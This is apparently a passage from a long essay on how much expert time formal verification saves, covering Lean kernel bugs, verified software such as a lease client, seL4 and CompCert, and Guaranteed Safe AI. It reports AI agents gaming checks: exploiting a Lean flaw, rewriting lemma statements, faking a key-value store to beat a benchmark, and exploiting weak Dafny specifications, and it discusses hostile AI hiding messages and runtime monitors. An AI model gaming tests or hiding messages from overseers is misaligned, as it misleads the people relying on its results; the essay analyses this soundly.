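Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them is a burden that brings little benefit. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, the kernel failed and so did the second checker. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

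In the 1970s, Robin Milner designed a programming language in which a theorem is a value of a protected type. Only a few functions, one for each rule of inference, can create such values. If a program holds a theorem, those rules must have produced it, so the program doesn't need to keep the proof. The proof assistants HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle follow this design.

De Moura's postmortem on August 1 weakened the claim about second checkers that Paulson had made on July 30. Nanoda caught all of the further kernel bugs that Selsam found. But Selsam's AI system was searching for those bugs, so this shows only that nanoda would have stopped an attack. There still seems to be no public case in which a second checker was the first to expose a false proof that someone had presented as real. A later version of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that the project exposed one soundness bug in Lean.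 That happened while Carneiro was trying to prove the kernel correct, so it is better evidence for verification than for running a second checker.

Paulson has a stronger argument when he complains that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory and in the HOL systems, developers build complicated data types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake there cannot cause a contradiction. Borrowing Bertrand Russell's terms, he calls it "theft" to assume such features and "honest toil" to construct them.

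Lean 3 built nested data types from simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its entire release history. That method was slow and did not cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, where the code for it contained the Collatz bug.

Lean 3 also stored proofs but kept these constructions out of the kernel, which counts against Paulson's further suggestion that storing proofs pushes everything into it. Lean's developers could therefore shrink the kernel without giving up stored proofs. Breitner took a step in this direction in August with a tool that builds Lean's data types, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that they behave as they should.

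Stored proofs can also be checked in a separate process, which matters more with AI-written code. In Milner's design, the code that searches for a proof usually runs in the same process as the kernel, and the programming language has to keep the two apart. De Moura points out that a malicious author can modify memory directly, so the kernel has to be able to reject bad proofs in its own process. Storing proofs also lets people recheck old results with a newer kernel, as in con-leche's check of Mathlib, much of which is older than con-leche.

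De Moura and Paulson agree more than their posts suggest. Paulson accepts that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and the safest system he mentions is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. De Moura relies on many kernels but is also paying for verified ones. Carneiro explains that testing alone is not enough because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought an error was possible.

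### Have AI agents exploited kernel bugs?

An AI agent that has to prove a theorem could in principle look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner writes that he has not seen an agent try this in Lean without explicit instructions, only "publicity stunts" that made agents look sneaky.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is nearly an exception. Without being asked to, it produced proofs that exploited a flaw in an old version of Lean, but the flaw was outside the kernel. The agents in the MIP\* = RE project also got around checks, mostly by changing what a lemma claimed. That is much easier than breaking a kernel, so agents looking for a shortcut will probably keep trying it first.

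One person's experience is limited evidence, and an exploit that got past every kernel would look like an ordinary proof. Con-leche reduces this worry because people can run it on proofs that earlier kernels accepted.

### Who did the work, and for how long

The developers haven't published the total hours spent on the kernel, but the dates allow a rough estimate. De Moura's postmortem mentions eight other people who reported bugs, wrote kernels, reviewed fixes or suggested tests. If each of the nine spent a 40-hour week on the response, the total would be 360 hours. Con-leche shipped 11 weeks after Breitner started his first design, which would be 440 hours of full-time work. He was officially on leave for much of that time, so the true figure may be lower. Breitner calls lean4lean a multi-year project, and two full-time years would add 4,000 hours.

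That makes about 4,800 hours, most of it from a project that began before the bugs of 2026. The time spent on kernel assurance is small per result only when many results share it. Divided among the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, it comes to about one minute each. If only 1,000 AI-written results needed this level of assurance, it would come to almost five hours each, about ten times the half hour assumed earlier for reading a statement.

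The work also recurs. Three months before the Collatz case, Gopinathan wrote in *log who watches the watchers*, a post on his blog kirancodes, that the cost of finding security bugs "is collapsing". Someone has to confirm and fix each bug that AI makes easier to find, then release new versions of any kernel it affects. Users also have to update, as the outdated nanoda showed. Even a verified kernel needs maintenance. Adjedj is simplifying the logic that all the kernels implement, and Breitner has to revise con-leche and repair its proof after each change.

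But AI also reduces the cost. Claude wrote con-leche, and Selsam's system found bugs before any known misuse of them. A kernel is a small program with a limited number of mistakes, and Breitner describes the run of discoveries in 2026 as a "short spike". If he is right, *F* rose sharply for a few months and will now settle at the cost of maintaining several kernels and their proofs. The number of results that share this cost is also growing, so the cost per result could fall even if *F* doesn't.

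Longer proofs may have the opposite effect. The cost model in the first section assumes that length affects only machine time, but in October de Moura called scalability a major concern. One theorem's repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current way of exporting proofs to external kernels cannot handle projects that large, so engineers are working on more compact formats and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. Their time counts toward *F* and does not depend on any single proof, but they would not need to do this work if proofs had stayed short.

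## Verified software: reading the specification instead of the code

Con-leche and con-ron, the Lean kernels with proofs of their own, are examples of verified software. To verify a program, someone writes a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and proves that the code satisfies it. An expert can then read the specification instead of the code, much as a mathematician reads a theorem's statement instead of its proof. The time this saves depends on the specification's length and on how easily an expert can tell whether it is right.

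### A lock built in three hours

When several computers share a task, they can use a lock to control which one may act. For example, if two servers are ready to charge a customer's card, only the one holding the lock should do it. A server may crash while holding a lock, so many systems use leases, which are locks that expire unless the holder renews them.

In November 2026 Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, presented lease client, a program of this kind. It stores a record of who holds the lock in either Aurora DSQL or DynamoDB, two Amazon databases. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026), he estimates that the program took about three hours of his time and a day of work by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. He has not read any of the implementation, but he expects it to have fewer bugs for its length than any other code from his 30-year career.

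The rest of the project is based on the specification, which has four parts. It lists the properties that should always hold, such as that two clients never have a valid lease at the same time, and states the assumptions behind them. It describes, in structured prose, the protocol by which clients take and give up the lock. It also describes how Brooker expects the two databases to behave.

When Brooker calls the code correct, he means that it matches this specification. He adds that this is useful only if the specification matches what programmers using the library expect.

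### The main property in words and in Lean

In words, the main property is that at most one client holds a lease it judges valid. The formal version takes two lines:

```
ghost relation valid (c : client) := holds c ∧ now ≤ stamp c + holdMax
safety [mutual_exclusion] checkMutex → (valid C ∧ valid D → C = D)
```

The first line defines a client `c`'s lease as valid when `c` holds the lock and the current time is no later than `c`'s time stamp plus a fixed maximum. The second line requires that if clients C and D both have valid leases, they are the same client. Suppose the maximum is 10 seconds and client A's stamp is 100. As long as A holds the lock, its lease is valid until time 110, and no other client may have a valid lease before then.

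A reader still has to look up `holds`, `stamp` and the other terms, especially `checkMutex`, so the property has some definitional depth. `checkMutex` seems to turn the check on, and the property requires nothing while the check is off. If nothing ever turned it on, the property would be true of any protocol, including one that gave the lock to everybody.

### Proofs about the code and a search through a model

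Brooker split the program into a core, which contains the lease algorithm and does no input or output, and a separate part that communicates with the databases. Aeneas, the tool that Breitner used to verify con-ron, translates the core from Rust into Lean, so the Lean proofs are about the code that runs rather than a simplified version of it. They show that the core never panics (Rust's term for stopping abruptly on an error) and that it handles timing correctly.

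Conflicts between clients are harder to study this way, because they depend on the order in which several machines act and fail. Brooker wrote a model, a simplified description of the whole protocol. A Lean-based tool called Veil starts from the model's initial state and works out every state that could come next, checking the safety properties at each one, until it finds no new states. For two clients and a few steps and writes, it checked 10,198,126 different states.

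That search is conclusive for a system of that size, but a third client could in principle cause a new problem. To cover systems of every size, Brooker uses inductive invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that no step can break. A simplified example is "only the client that the database names as owner has a valid lease". This holds at the start, when nobody has a lease. If every possible step preserves it, it always holds, and two clients can't both have valid leases because the database names only one owner. The proof of mutual exclusion relies on an outside solver, cvc5, so Brooker has to trust its answers. He expects that Lean could prove the same properties without cvc5 if an agent spent more time on the proofs.

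A proof about a model is worth little if the program behaves differently. Brooker links the two with a refinement proof, which shows that everything the core does corresponds to something the model allows. Any property that holds in every run of the model therefore also holds for the core.

Many projects lack this link. For example, *TLA-Verus* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, reviews a project in which AI agents translated existing specifications into another language and proved properties of the translations. The project did not establish that the translations meant the same as the originals, and it did not connect either to running code. Amazon's authorization language Cedar is an intermediate case. Its developers test the production code against a Lean specification, according to Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*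 (2026).

Brooker also tests the lease client in simulations that inject failures and force 15 rare events. The same Lean code checks each state of the model and of the simulations.

### Checking for empty proofs

A program that never grants a lease satisfies mutual exclusion perfectly, so a proof of that property could be correct and still worthless. Brooker guards against this with a statement that is false on purpose:

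```
safety [witness_no_second_session] witness → ¬ (holds C ∧ myFence C ≥ 2)
```

Each new holder of the lock gets a higher number, called a fence, so the line means that no session after the first ever holds the lock. When Brooker switches `witness` on, Veil has to find a counterexample, a run where a second session acquires the lock. If it found none, the lock could never change hands in the model, and mutual exclusion would hold trivially.

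He also uses mutation testing, deliberately changing something and confirming that the proofs, the search or the simulations then fail. Another test inserts a false condition into a proof to check that Lean rejects it. Automated checks also look for `sorry` and new axioms. Once someone has set all of this up, it takes machine time to run, but an expert has to decide which mistakes to test for.

### If a clock or a database misbehaves

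The formal property uses a single value, `now`, for every client, but each real computer has its own clock. Suppose leases last 10 seconds and client A's clock runs at half speed. After 12 seconds, A's clock has advanced by only 6, so A still treats its lease as valid, although client B may already have taken the lock. The property would then fail on the actual machines, even though the proof is correct for the model.

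A badly timed pause can make two clients act at once even if the clocks are perfect. Suppose A checks its lease after 9.9 seconds, finds it valid, and then freezes for 5 seconds while its software frees memory. The lease expires, B acquires the lock, and A resumes while B is also acting. *Distributed Lock Manager* calls this a split-brain scenario. It does not violate Brooker's property, because A would find its lease invalid if it checked again. The library therefore comes with an instruction that programs act within a set time after checking, but it can't enforce this.

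For data stored in the same database as the lock, Brooker offers a safer method, the fenced write, which does not depend on clocks. The database accepts a fenced write only from the session it currently records as the lock's owner. When A wakes up and tries to write, the database rejects the write because B is now the owner. Using the refinement link, Brooker proves that fence numbers only ever increase and that every successful fenced write came from the current owner. But a fenced write protects only what is in the database, so if the task was to charge a customer's card, A could still charge it a second time.

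These proofs also assume that the databases behave as the specification describes. If a database let two clients each find the lock free and record themselves as its owner, they could conflict even if the client program were proved correct. The simulations wouldn't reveal this fault, because their simulated database follows the specification. Brooker also acknowledges that the proofs about the code depend on Aeneas translating it correctly.

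The three hours included designing the program, so they don't measure only the time an expert needs for checking. Someone else who wanted to rely on the lease client would have to read the specification and know enough about DynamoDB to judge the assumptions. Mathematicians don't have to judge assumptions of that kind, since no outside service can make a proved theorem about prime numbers false.

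### seL4 and CompCert

Before AI, verification on this scale took years. Two projects from the 2000s are still the standard examples. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the memory and devices each program can use. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in C into machine instructions. The table gives their sizes in 2009.

| | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Work |
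|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 4,900 | About 200,000 | About 25 person-years |
| CompCert | About 5,900 | About 4,200 | About 31,900 | About 3 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, puts the total work at 25 person-years, including design, documentation and research into new tools. The proof took about 20 of those person-years. The team estimated that it could verify a similar kernel in 6.

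In both projects, the specification is more than half as long as the code. At one minute a line, an expert could read seL4's specification in 82 hours and its 7,500 lines of verified code in 125. Reading the specification instead of the code therefore saves only about a third of the time, whereas a reader of Fermat's Last Theorem can skip 13 million lines.

Reading the code would give much weaker assurance, however. Testing had found 16 bugs in seL4, and verification found about 460 more, according to slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research organization where the team worked. About 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. Experts who had read and approved the original specification would have relied on a document with nearly as many known errors as the code. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification exposed these errors, just as trying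 to prove theorems exposes misformalizations.

The table lists 4,200 lines for CompCert, but a reader needs only some of them. The compiler translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and the 4,200 lines include the definitions of all of them. The final theorem concerns only the C program and the resulting machine instructions, so a reader can skip the languages in between. The reader still needs the definition of the source language, which takes 1,100 lines, the definition of the target language, and some shared definitions, such as how computer memory works.

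Both proofs leave some code out. seL4's proof assumes that the C compiler and the hardware work correctly, and it does not cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Testers using Csmith, a program that generates random C code to test compilers, later found bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert, some of which made it silently produce wrong instructions. The proved parts did much better. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the testers as saying that, after about six processor-years of testing, they had not found in CompCert the "middle-end bugs" they found in every other compiler.

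Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list other things that could go wrong. To run CompCert, its developers translate it from Rocq into another language, OCaml, and connect it to handwritten OCaml code. A programmer could assume in Rocq that an outside function always returns at least 3, then supply one that returns 0. Rocq would prove a result true while the running program printed "false". CompCert's developers avoid such assumptions, but the compiler's proof can't rule them out.

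CompCert's theorem also has two conditions, that compilation succeeds and that the C program does nothing that the rules of C leave undefined. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy the theorem. According to a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a post on a compiler researcher's blog, Csmith found cases in which a later version of CompCert stopped with an internal error. Those failures were annoying but did not contradict the theorem.

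People still use CompCert where errors would have serious consequences. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in safety systems for nuclear plants. The developers of these systems strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that the proof does not cover.

### Why specifications are harder to check than theorems

Reviewers could compare the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis with a conjecture mathematicians had understood since 1859. Most software has no such established statement to check a specification against, only its users' expectations, many of which they have never written down.

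Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what users want and what they ask for. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) reports an example from his talk. Researchers asked an agent to build the fastest possible key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. One version was six times faster than anything before it, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated each test value from its name by a fixed formula, so the agent's program recalculated the values when they were requested.

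A short formal specification, such as "a read returns the last value written under that name", would have caught this, because the agent's program violates it as soon as someone stores a value that doesn't fit the formula. But a specification doesn't restrict behavior it doesn't mention, so this one would also permit a database that lost everything in a power cut or took an hour to answer.

Tan ran into the same problem while training models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and changed the training method, the share rose from 9.7 to only 31.1 percent. Faulty statements did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but a model that also writes the program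 can produce one that is easy to verify. For instance, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

Proof attempts also catch fewer mistakes when AI writes the code from the specification. In seL4, people wrote the code and the specification separately, so a mistake in one usually conflicted with the other. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) argues that this redundancy disappears if a model derives one from the other. The code then repeats the specification's mistakes, and the proof still succeeds. Lease client has this weakness to some extent, because everything in it came from one specification.

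Researchers at Brown University have tried to restore the redundancy with a tool called PICK. It takes several candidate specifications and looks for concrete situations in which they differ, and the user then chooses the right behavior. For the lease client, the user might have to decide whether a lease that runs until time 110 is still valid at exactly 110. Brooker's definition uses `≤`, so it is. This question is much easier to answer than whether the whole formula is correct, but the user sees only differences between the candidates.

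Requirements also change, while theorem statements usually don't. When the seL4 team added a feature that changed less than 5 percent of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. A simpler addition took less than a week. AI can now do much of the work of updating proofs, but an expert still has to read the new specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on software security, warns that an organization under pressure to release a product may weaken its specification until the proof passes, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

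Ordinary business software has all of these problems. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website that Claude Code wrote entirely in Lean, with 1,033 lines of server code. The author defines a correct implementation as one that passes the official test suites, and proves only a few properties in Lean. A complete specification would have to describe every page and button, and might well be longer than the program.

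### Components with short contracts

These objections are much weaker for components whose job is easy to describe and rarely changes. For example, a compiler should preserve what a program does, and a lock should have one holder at a time. Many other programs depend on such components, so one careful review of a specification can serve thousands of users. In the cost model from the first section, that review counts toward the shared cost *F*. Brooker justifies the effort he spent on a lease client with a similar argument, and says he would not set the same standard for most business software.

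For some components, reviewers can compare the specification with a published standard. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of untrusted solvers. Human and independent reviewers examined every specification and found defects, some in the published standards. No person read the parsers, which interpret the input, although the results depend on them.

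If people supply a good specification, AI can often write the code and prove that it meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 38.0 percent of 4,006 Lean programming tasks, the best result for a single model. The best model on Dafny tasks that required only verification solved 89.2 percent of 782.

Models have since taken on larger systems. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on 43 Lean projects, each with several modules, for which they must write the code and the proofs. The strongest agent satisfied over 80 percent of the individual specifications but had trouble keeping whole projects consistent. People reviewed all of the specifications by hand, because the benchmark's automatic audit can show that a specification is satisfiable but not that it is right.

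Proofs about distributed systems have also become much cheaper. Engineers often describe such systems in a language called TLA+, then search small versions of them for errors, as Brooker did with Veil. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), almost nobody wrote full proofs until recently because they took too much expertise. The benchmark has 265 proof targets from 95 specifications of real systems. On the 70 hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 44.3 percent with up to three attempts at each. The successful proofs averaged about 500 lines. The whole run cost $329, or about $11 per success.

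Results are much worse when AI agents also have to write the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal verification to 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An audit rejected 92 percent of the specifications that agents wrote for problems they failed to resolve, and 51 percent of those for problems they did resolve. An expert who accepted a machine-written specification because the code seemed to work would be wrong about half the time.

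A poor specification does less harm if the goal is only to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software toolkits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the distinction is sound. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by looking at the code, so a mistaken specification wastes only the time spent on a false alarm. But someone has to check the whole specification before anyone can rely on a claim that no bugs remain.

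## Guaranteed Safe AI and claims about the physical world

Specifications for locks and compilers describe what programs do. Some researchers also want to prove that an AI system's actions will not cause harm in the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general design. If it worked, an expert could read a safety requirement instead of an AI system's plans and code, and formal proof would save experts time far beyond mathematics.

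### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the system or one of its outputs meets the specification. It may produce a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model is necessary because a requirement such as "this plan injures nobody" depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer.

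A small Lean theorem has the same structure, although Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, wrote it to teach Lean to control engineers. Let *x*ₖ be the difference, in degrees, between a room's temperature and its target after *k* minutes. The world model is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *a* × *x*ₖ

The specification is that a difference starting within *r* degrees stays within *r* degrees forever. The theorem is that this holds whenever *a* is between −1 and 1, because the difference then never grows from one minute to the next. If *a* is 0.9, a difference of 5 degrees shrinks to 4.5 and then 4.05. If a blocked vent has raised the real room's *a* to 1.01, the difference doubles in about 70 minutes. The theorem is still true but no longer applies to that room.

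Dalrymple and colleagues rank several ways to build each part. A world model could be a simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. They propose uses ranging from translating computer code to screening DNA orders and stabilizing the climate.

### Trusting the proof instead of the AI

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the object found is a needle. They note that people can write a proof checker in just a few hundred lines of code. People would have to understand that checker, but not the proof or the AI system that wrote it. A hostile system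 could withhold a proof, but it could not make a sound checker accept an invalid one.

Mathematicians accepted the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude had found it, which supports this part of the case.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the idea to software through proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and suitably designed hardware will not run a program without such a proof. They give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. If the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones all required proofs of safety, the plan could fail at any stage.

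In this scheme, AI would discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would still be responsible for the specification, with help from AI. Most of the programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily.

Even a correct answer could do damage if the AI system hid something in it, such as instructions to another program. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes also requiring a proof that no other answer is correct. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers met the specification, the system's choice among them could convey ten bits.

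Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost per system to fall. Developers have to repeat safety tests for each new AI system, but they could reuse a good specification and the methods for verifying it. Reviewing these would count toward the shared cost *F* in the cost model from the first section. If the review took 10,000 hours and 1,000 systems relied on it, each system's share would be 10 hours.

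This is a strong argument that people don't have to trust the AI system, but it holds only if the world model is accurate and the specification rules out the harms people care about. The checker can't confirm either condition.

### Proofs about an approximate world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann's reply quotes at length, objects that any proof will be about a "severely simplified" representation of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

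Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as long as the truth always lies within that range. Formal-methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation. In the example of the room, doors, visitors and the weather might change the temperature by up to 0.4 degrees a minute in either direction. If *a* is 0.9 and the difference is at most 5 degrees, the next difference is at most

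0.9 × 5 + 0.4 = 4.9

The temperature therefore stays within 5 degrees of the target, and nobody has to predict when a door will open. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions, since it needs only a reliable limit on them.

But a wider range makes the specification harder to prove. If the disturbance could reach 0.6 degrees, the limit would be 5.1 and the proof would fail. An engineer has to choose a range wide enough to cover the disturbances that actually occur but narrow enough for the proof to succeed. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that such ranges are feasible for the systems that matter. Someone in the same discussion asks how anyone could produce one for human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviors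 for each person, but a set that includes everything people might do could make most plans impossible to verify.

Another reply is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that someone has proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

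(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the Safeguarded AI program described below, replies to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. That is a fair defense of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's criticism applies more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about making harmful actions "provably impossible". In either case, experts have to estimate ε because the kernel cannot supply it. They would probably rely on tests and past failures, although the proposal was meant to give more assurance than testing can.

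The formula favors short guarantees, and Ammann describes a way to make them useful. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. The design works only where a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time.

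Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to the backup if observations contradict the world model. The critic who objected to the ranges thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes the guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if someone can tell when those assumptions fail. But needing a monitor shows how much the guarantee depends on evidence from outside the proof.

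Biology is a harder case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a proof about viruses could be much simpler than a simulation of the human body. The proof would model each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect a person. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

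### A lemma about noise

Mejari and colleagues give a small, exact example of the gap between a theorem and a machine. They work in system identification, where researchers build mathematical models of machines from measurements. They formalized a lemma, from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook, about recovering random noise after part of a system has altered it.

Let *e*(*t*) be the noise at time *t*. In their example, the engineer sees only

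*v*(*t*) = *e*(*t*) − ½*e*(*t* − 1)

The lemma's inverse filter should recover the noise from these measurements:

*e*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + ½*v*(*t* − 1) + ¼*v*(*t* − 2) + …

Suppose the noise is zero at first, then 4, then 6. The measurements are 4 and then 6 − 2 = 4. The filter correctly returns 4 and then 4 + 2 = 6.

Suppose each noise value has always been exactly half the one before: …, 8, 4, 2, 1, ½, and so on. Every measurement is then zero, so the filter returns zero, which is wrong. Ljung's proof misses this case because it changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum, which is not always valid. Lean rejected the step until Mejari and colleagues justified it, but they had to find the counterexample themselves.

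There are two ways to repair the lemma. If the noise never exceeds some fixed limit, the filter always works. If the noise can be arbitrarily large but has finite variance, as Ljung assumes, the filter works with probability one. The halving sequence is still possible but has probability zero. The formal version assumes that both filters are stable, that the second is the inverse of the first, and that the noise's average size stays below some limit.

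The kernel confirms that the conclusion follows from these assumptions. It can't check whether a particular machine satisfies them, so an engineer has to decide that. Measurements alone may not settle the question, because a year of readings below 10 volts doesn't rule out noise that exceeds 10 volts once a century.

The engineer may also have the wrong filter. Suppose the machine really subtracts 0.6 of the previous value instead of half, and the noise is 10 once and zero afterward. The measurements are 10, −6 and 0. The inverse filter returns 10, −1 and −0.5 instead of 10, 0 and 0. The lemma is still valid, but the engineer has applied it to a machine it does not describe.

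An expert could read the lemma's few assumptions in minutes, but confirming that they hold for one machine might take days of measurement. The formula for *H* has no term for that work.

### Defining harm and reviewing the model

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The specification could forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may fail once a capable system optimizes against it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

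Ammann replies that engineers can often specify particular states to avoid instead of defining harm in general. For example, an electrical grid has limits on voltage and load, and people can inspect and criticize these limits when they are explicit. She concedes that natural language is too open a domain for this, and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. She recommends it for grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. This narrower scope makes the proposal more plausible, but it excludes much of what people now use AI for.

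A detailed world model may also take more expert time than it saves. A post on the forum LessWrong by people who work on formal methods gives the example of nuclear reactor control software. A proof about the software alone doesn't cover the compiler, the chip or the reactor's temperature. Describing them makes the theorem's statement much longer, and someone has to review the additions. If the control program has 5,000 lines and the model of everything around it has 50,000, an expert reading one line a minute would need 83 hours for the program and 833 for the model.

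As Dalrymple and colleagues expect, reusing the model would spread that cost, but only while the model remains accurate. Unlike the definition of a prime number, a model of how people behave can become outdated, because people respond to new technology. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that drivers who are used to self-driving cars may become more aggressive around them. Experts would then have to revise and recheck the model, incurring *F* again.

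Dickson doubts that AI will help enough with modeling before it becomes too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples to specifications much sooner. She doesn't want them to do all the modeling, because they could introduce mistakes or deliberate deception, and she wants humans to be able to audit the model. Faster drafting could give reviewers more to read, as with Mathlib.

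Dickson adds that someone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them and that the machine has no hidden flaws or backdoors. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could reduce the number of inspections, but people would still need a reason to trust the hardware.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the approach since mid-2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* program, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Under its first director, Dalrymple, the program set out to show that advanced AI could control physical systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's outputs.

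Both parts of the plan changed. ARIA canceled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

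These reasons concern the speed and availability of AI, so the change is not evidence that ARIA tried to model the physical world and failed. But it postpones the most relevant test. ARIA's reported results for physical systems are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, which gives some idea of how much expert knowledge a world model needs. ARIA also lists 22 funded projects on the underlying theory, which aim to produce a common language for models, specifications and proofs.

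Eight newer projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann's letter inviting applications, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, described a plan for eight-week cycles in which an independent team would attack the projects' output. Such attacks can expose threats that the specification left out.

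Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now describes the remaining difficulty much as the program's critics do. According to the revised thesis, as proof search improves, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully. Part of the program therefore develops tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. If those tools work, they would reduce the reading time *r*, which better theorem provers cannot do.

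### Four conditions for flat checking

As the work grows, expert checking continues to require little effort only under four conditions. The claim must have an exact statement. That statement must be much shorter than the work that supports it. Experts must already trust the definitions it uses. And what the user wants to know must be whether the statement is true.

Fermat's Last Theorem meets all four. The table applies them to other kinds of work.

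| Condition | Physics derivation | Medical recommendation | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Yes | Only for parts of it | No |
| Statement much shorter than the work | Usually | No | No |
| Trusted definitions | For the mathematics | For a few calculations | No |
| Truth is what the user wants | If the question is what the equations imply | Not by itself | Rarely |

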